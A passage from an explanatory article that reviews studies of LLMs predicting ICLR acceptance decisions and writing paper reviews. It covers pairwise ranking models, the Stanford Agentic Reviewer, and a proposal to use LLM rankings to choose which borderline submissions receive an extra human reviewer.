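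| Zheng and colleagues' model | Compares papers, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Comparison alone did not consistently help. With a GPT model, ratings agreed with the human order slightly better than comparisons did, but with a Gemini model they agreed less well. When Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5 compare papers before they trained it, its AUROC was only 0.52, so nearly all of their model's ability came from the training.

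Fine-tuning alone isn't enough either. CycleReviewer did no better overall than a GPT model with good instructions and no fine-tuning. DeepReview was clearly better, but its 7-billion-parameter version had a kappa of only 0.09, so model size may have mattered as much as the method.

Zheng and colleagues report that their model beat DeepReview-14B by an average of 21.8% across eight measures. Much of that gain comes from one measure of how well a system identifies the very best papers. The two models were almost equally good at ranking the whole pool, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.40.

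The new model's kappa of 0.35 is about the same as that between two human committees at NeurIPS. But the model read only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't have found a faulty proof or a flawed experiment unless the abstract revealed it. It must have learned some mixture of the topics, claims and styles that ICLR reviewers tend to like, and therefore predicts the committee's decision more than it evaluates the research.

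The model also learned patterns that apply beyond ICLR. On samples of 500 papers from each of two other conferences in 2025, it ranked accepted papers above rejected ones by 18.5 percentile points at the International Conference on Machine Learning and by 15.9 at NeurIPS. If these are differences between average ranks, they correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.66, a modest drop from 0.74. However, these conferences cover similar subjects to ICLR, and their reviewers share many of the same tastes.

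The training also fixed Qwen2.5's strong bias toward whichever paper came first in the prompt. If a system always lists the paper with the lower submission number first, this bias moves those papers up the ranking. Randomizing the order within each pair also prevents this, but the bias then adds noise to every comparison.

A model trained to predict decisions doesn't necessarily write good comments. *ProReviewer* (2026) used the Bradley-Terry model to rank reviews from seven systems on how actionable, grounded, technically deep and verifiable they were. CycleReviewer came last on all four qualities, and DeepReview came second to last on three. CycleReviewer's grounding score implies that its review would beat one from the top system about 5% of the time. The top system was the study's own, which is a reason for some caution about its lead but not for doubting the low rankings of the other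 two. Earlier comparisons found models that wrote good comments but gave poor verdicts, and DeepReview seems to do the reverse.

*PaperScorer* (2026) uses a trained model to predict whether ICLR will accept the paper, then gives the prediction and a confidence score to a general LLM before it writes the review. The LLM is instructed to trust confident predictions strongly. This could improve the verdict, but the LLM may then look for reasons to justify the predicted decision, and readers of the review could not tell whether it had.

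### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free website that reviews papers for their authors. Jiang and Ng, who built it, describe how it works in *Tech Overview*. The system converts the PDF to text, searches for related papers, and chooses the most relevant. It reads only the abstracts of some and summarizes the full text of others, then writes its review using the paper and the summaries.

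Jiang and Ng calculated a paper's rating from the model's scores on seven qualities, including originality, soundness of the experiments and clarity, instead of asking the model for a rating directly. They used linear regression on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to find the weights for the seven scores that best reproduced the human ratings. The regression automatically corrects a constant offset. It should also reduce score compression, because two papers that would both get a 6 if the model rated them directly can still differ on some of the seven scores.

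On 147 other submissions from the same year, the results were close to those of a single human reviewer.

| Measure | Agentic Reviewer | One human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with another human's rating | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| AUROC for predicting acceptance | 0.75 | 0.84 |

With 147 papers, the system's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.54, so the system may be somewhat worse or somewhat better at reviewing than a person.

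Jiang and Ng point out that the comparison on acceptance favors the human reviewer, because the area chair saw that reviewer's rating before deciding. The advantage is large, since *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) found that a simple cut-off on the human ratings reproduces about 91% of ICLR decisions. A fairer benchmark would be the rating of an extra reviewer whose review the area chair never saw, and its AUROC would probably be lower than 0.84.

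An AUROC of 0.75 is among the better results for LLM reviewers, but Jiang and Ng did not test which part of the design produced it. The literature search, the seven scores and the regression could each have helped, or the underlying model may have been good. The figures apply only to ICLR, and the website shows authors a score only if they select ICLR as their target venue.

### Choosing which papers get another reviewer

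An AUROC between 0.7 and 0.75 is too low for deciding which papers to publish, but it may be enough for a less risky task. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an LLM only to decide which papers get spare human reviewers.

One proposal uses an LLM to choose which conference submissions get a fourth reviewer. Large conferences set a minimum number of reviews per paper and often have some reviewing capacity left over. ICLR 2024, for example, averaged 3.86 reviews per paper. An extra review is more useful for papers near the acceptance line, because it seldom changes the outcome for a very strong or very weak paper. Conferences usually learn which papers are near the line only after the first reviews arrive, when finding more reviewers can delay the process. The LLM therefore compares pairs of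 submissions before any person has read them, and the Bradley-Terry model uses these comparisons to rank the papers. Those near the expected cut-off get the extra reviewer. Reviewers and area chairs never see the ranking.

Epstein and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025. GPT-5-mini made 20,000 comparisons, reading up to ten pages of each paper, for about $120. The ranking's AUROC for acceptance was 0.686 after a quarter of the comparisons and 0.708 after all of them, so a conference could save most of the cost with little loss in AUROC.

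The ranking was much worse at finding borderline papers than at finding top papers. The researchers defined borderline papers as the 30% closest to the cut-off when ordered by ICLR's decisions and ratings. Of the papers in the ranking's borderline group, 41% met this definition, compared with the 30% expected from random selection.

Epstein and colleagues estimate the benefit with a short formula:

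improved decisions = (ρs − s²) × N × Δ

Here N is the number of submissions, s is the share that can get an extra review, ρ is the share of those reviews that go to borderline papers, and Δ is how much more often an extra review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on another paper. With 30,000 submissions and s at 0.3, there are 9,000 extra reviews. Random assignment would put 2,700 of them on borderline papers, and assignment by the LLM's ranking would put 3,690 there, which is 990 more. With Δ at 0.024, those 990 reviews improve about 24 decisions.

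The estimated 24 improved decisions would be a small gain for a conference of this size, and the estimate is uncertain. The margin of error for Δ runs from 0.003 to 0.045, or between 3 and 45 decisions. The comparisons would cost about $1,800 at discounted prices, or $75 per improved decision if the estimate is right.

"Improved" is also too strong a word, because the estimate of Δ counts all changed decisions, including any that changed for the worse. The researchers removed one human review at a time and checked whether a statistical model would then predict a different decision. More reviews should make decisions more reliable on average, but only a trial that gives extra reviewers to randomly chosen papers could measure the benefit properly. Epstein and colleagues suggest such a pilot.

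Authors might try to influence the ranking to get an extra reviewer. Epstein and colleagues consider this impractical because an author would need to know how good the other submissions were. They also recommend assigning some of the extra reviews at random, so that a fourth review doesn't reveal that a paper is borderline.

The random share would also reduce the effect of the ranking's biases. If GPT-5-mini undervalues theory as GPT-4o mini did, a borderline theory paper would rank too low and miss its extra review. It would still have the usual number of human reviewers and a human area chair, so it would lose one opinion rather than be wrongly rejected by the model.
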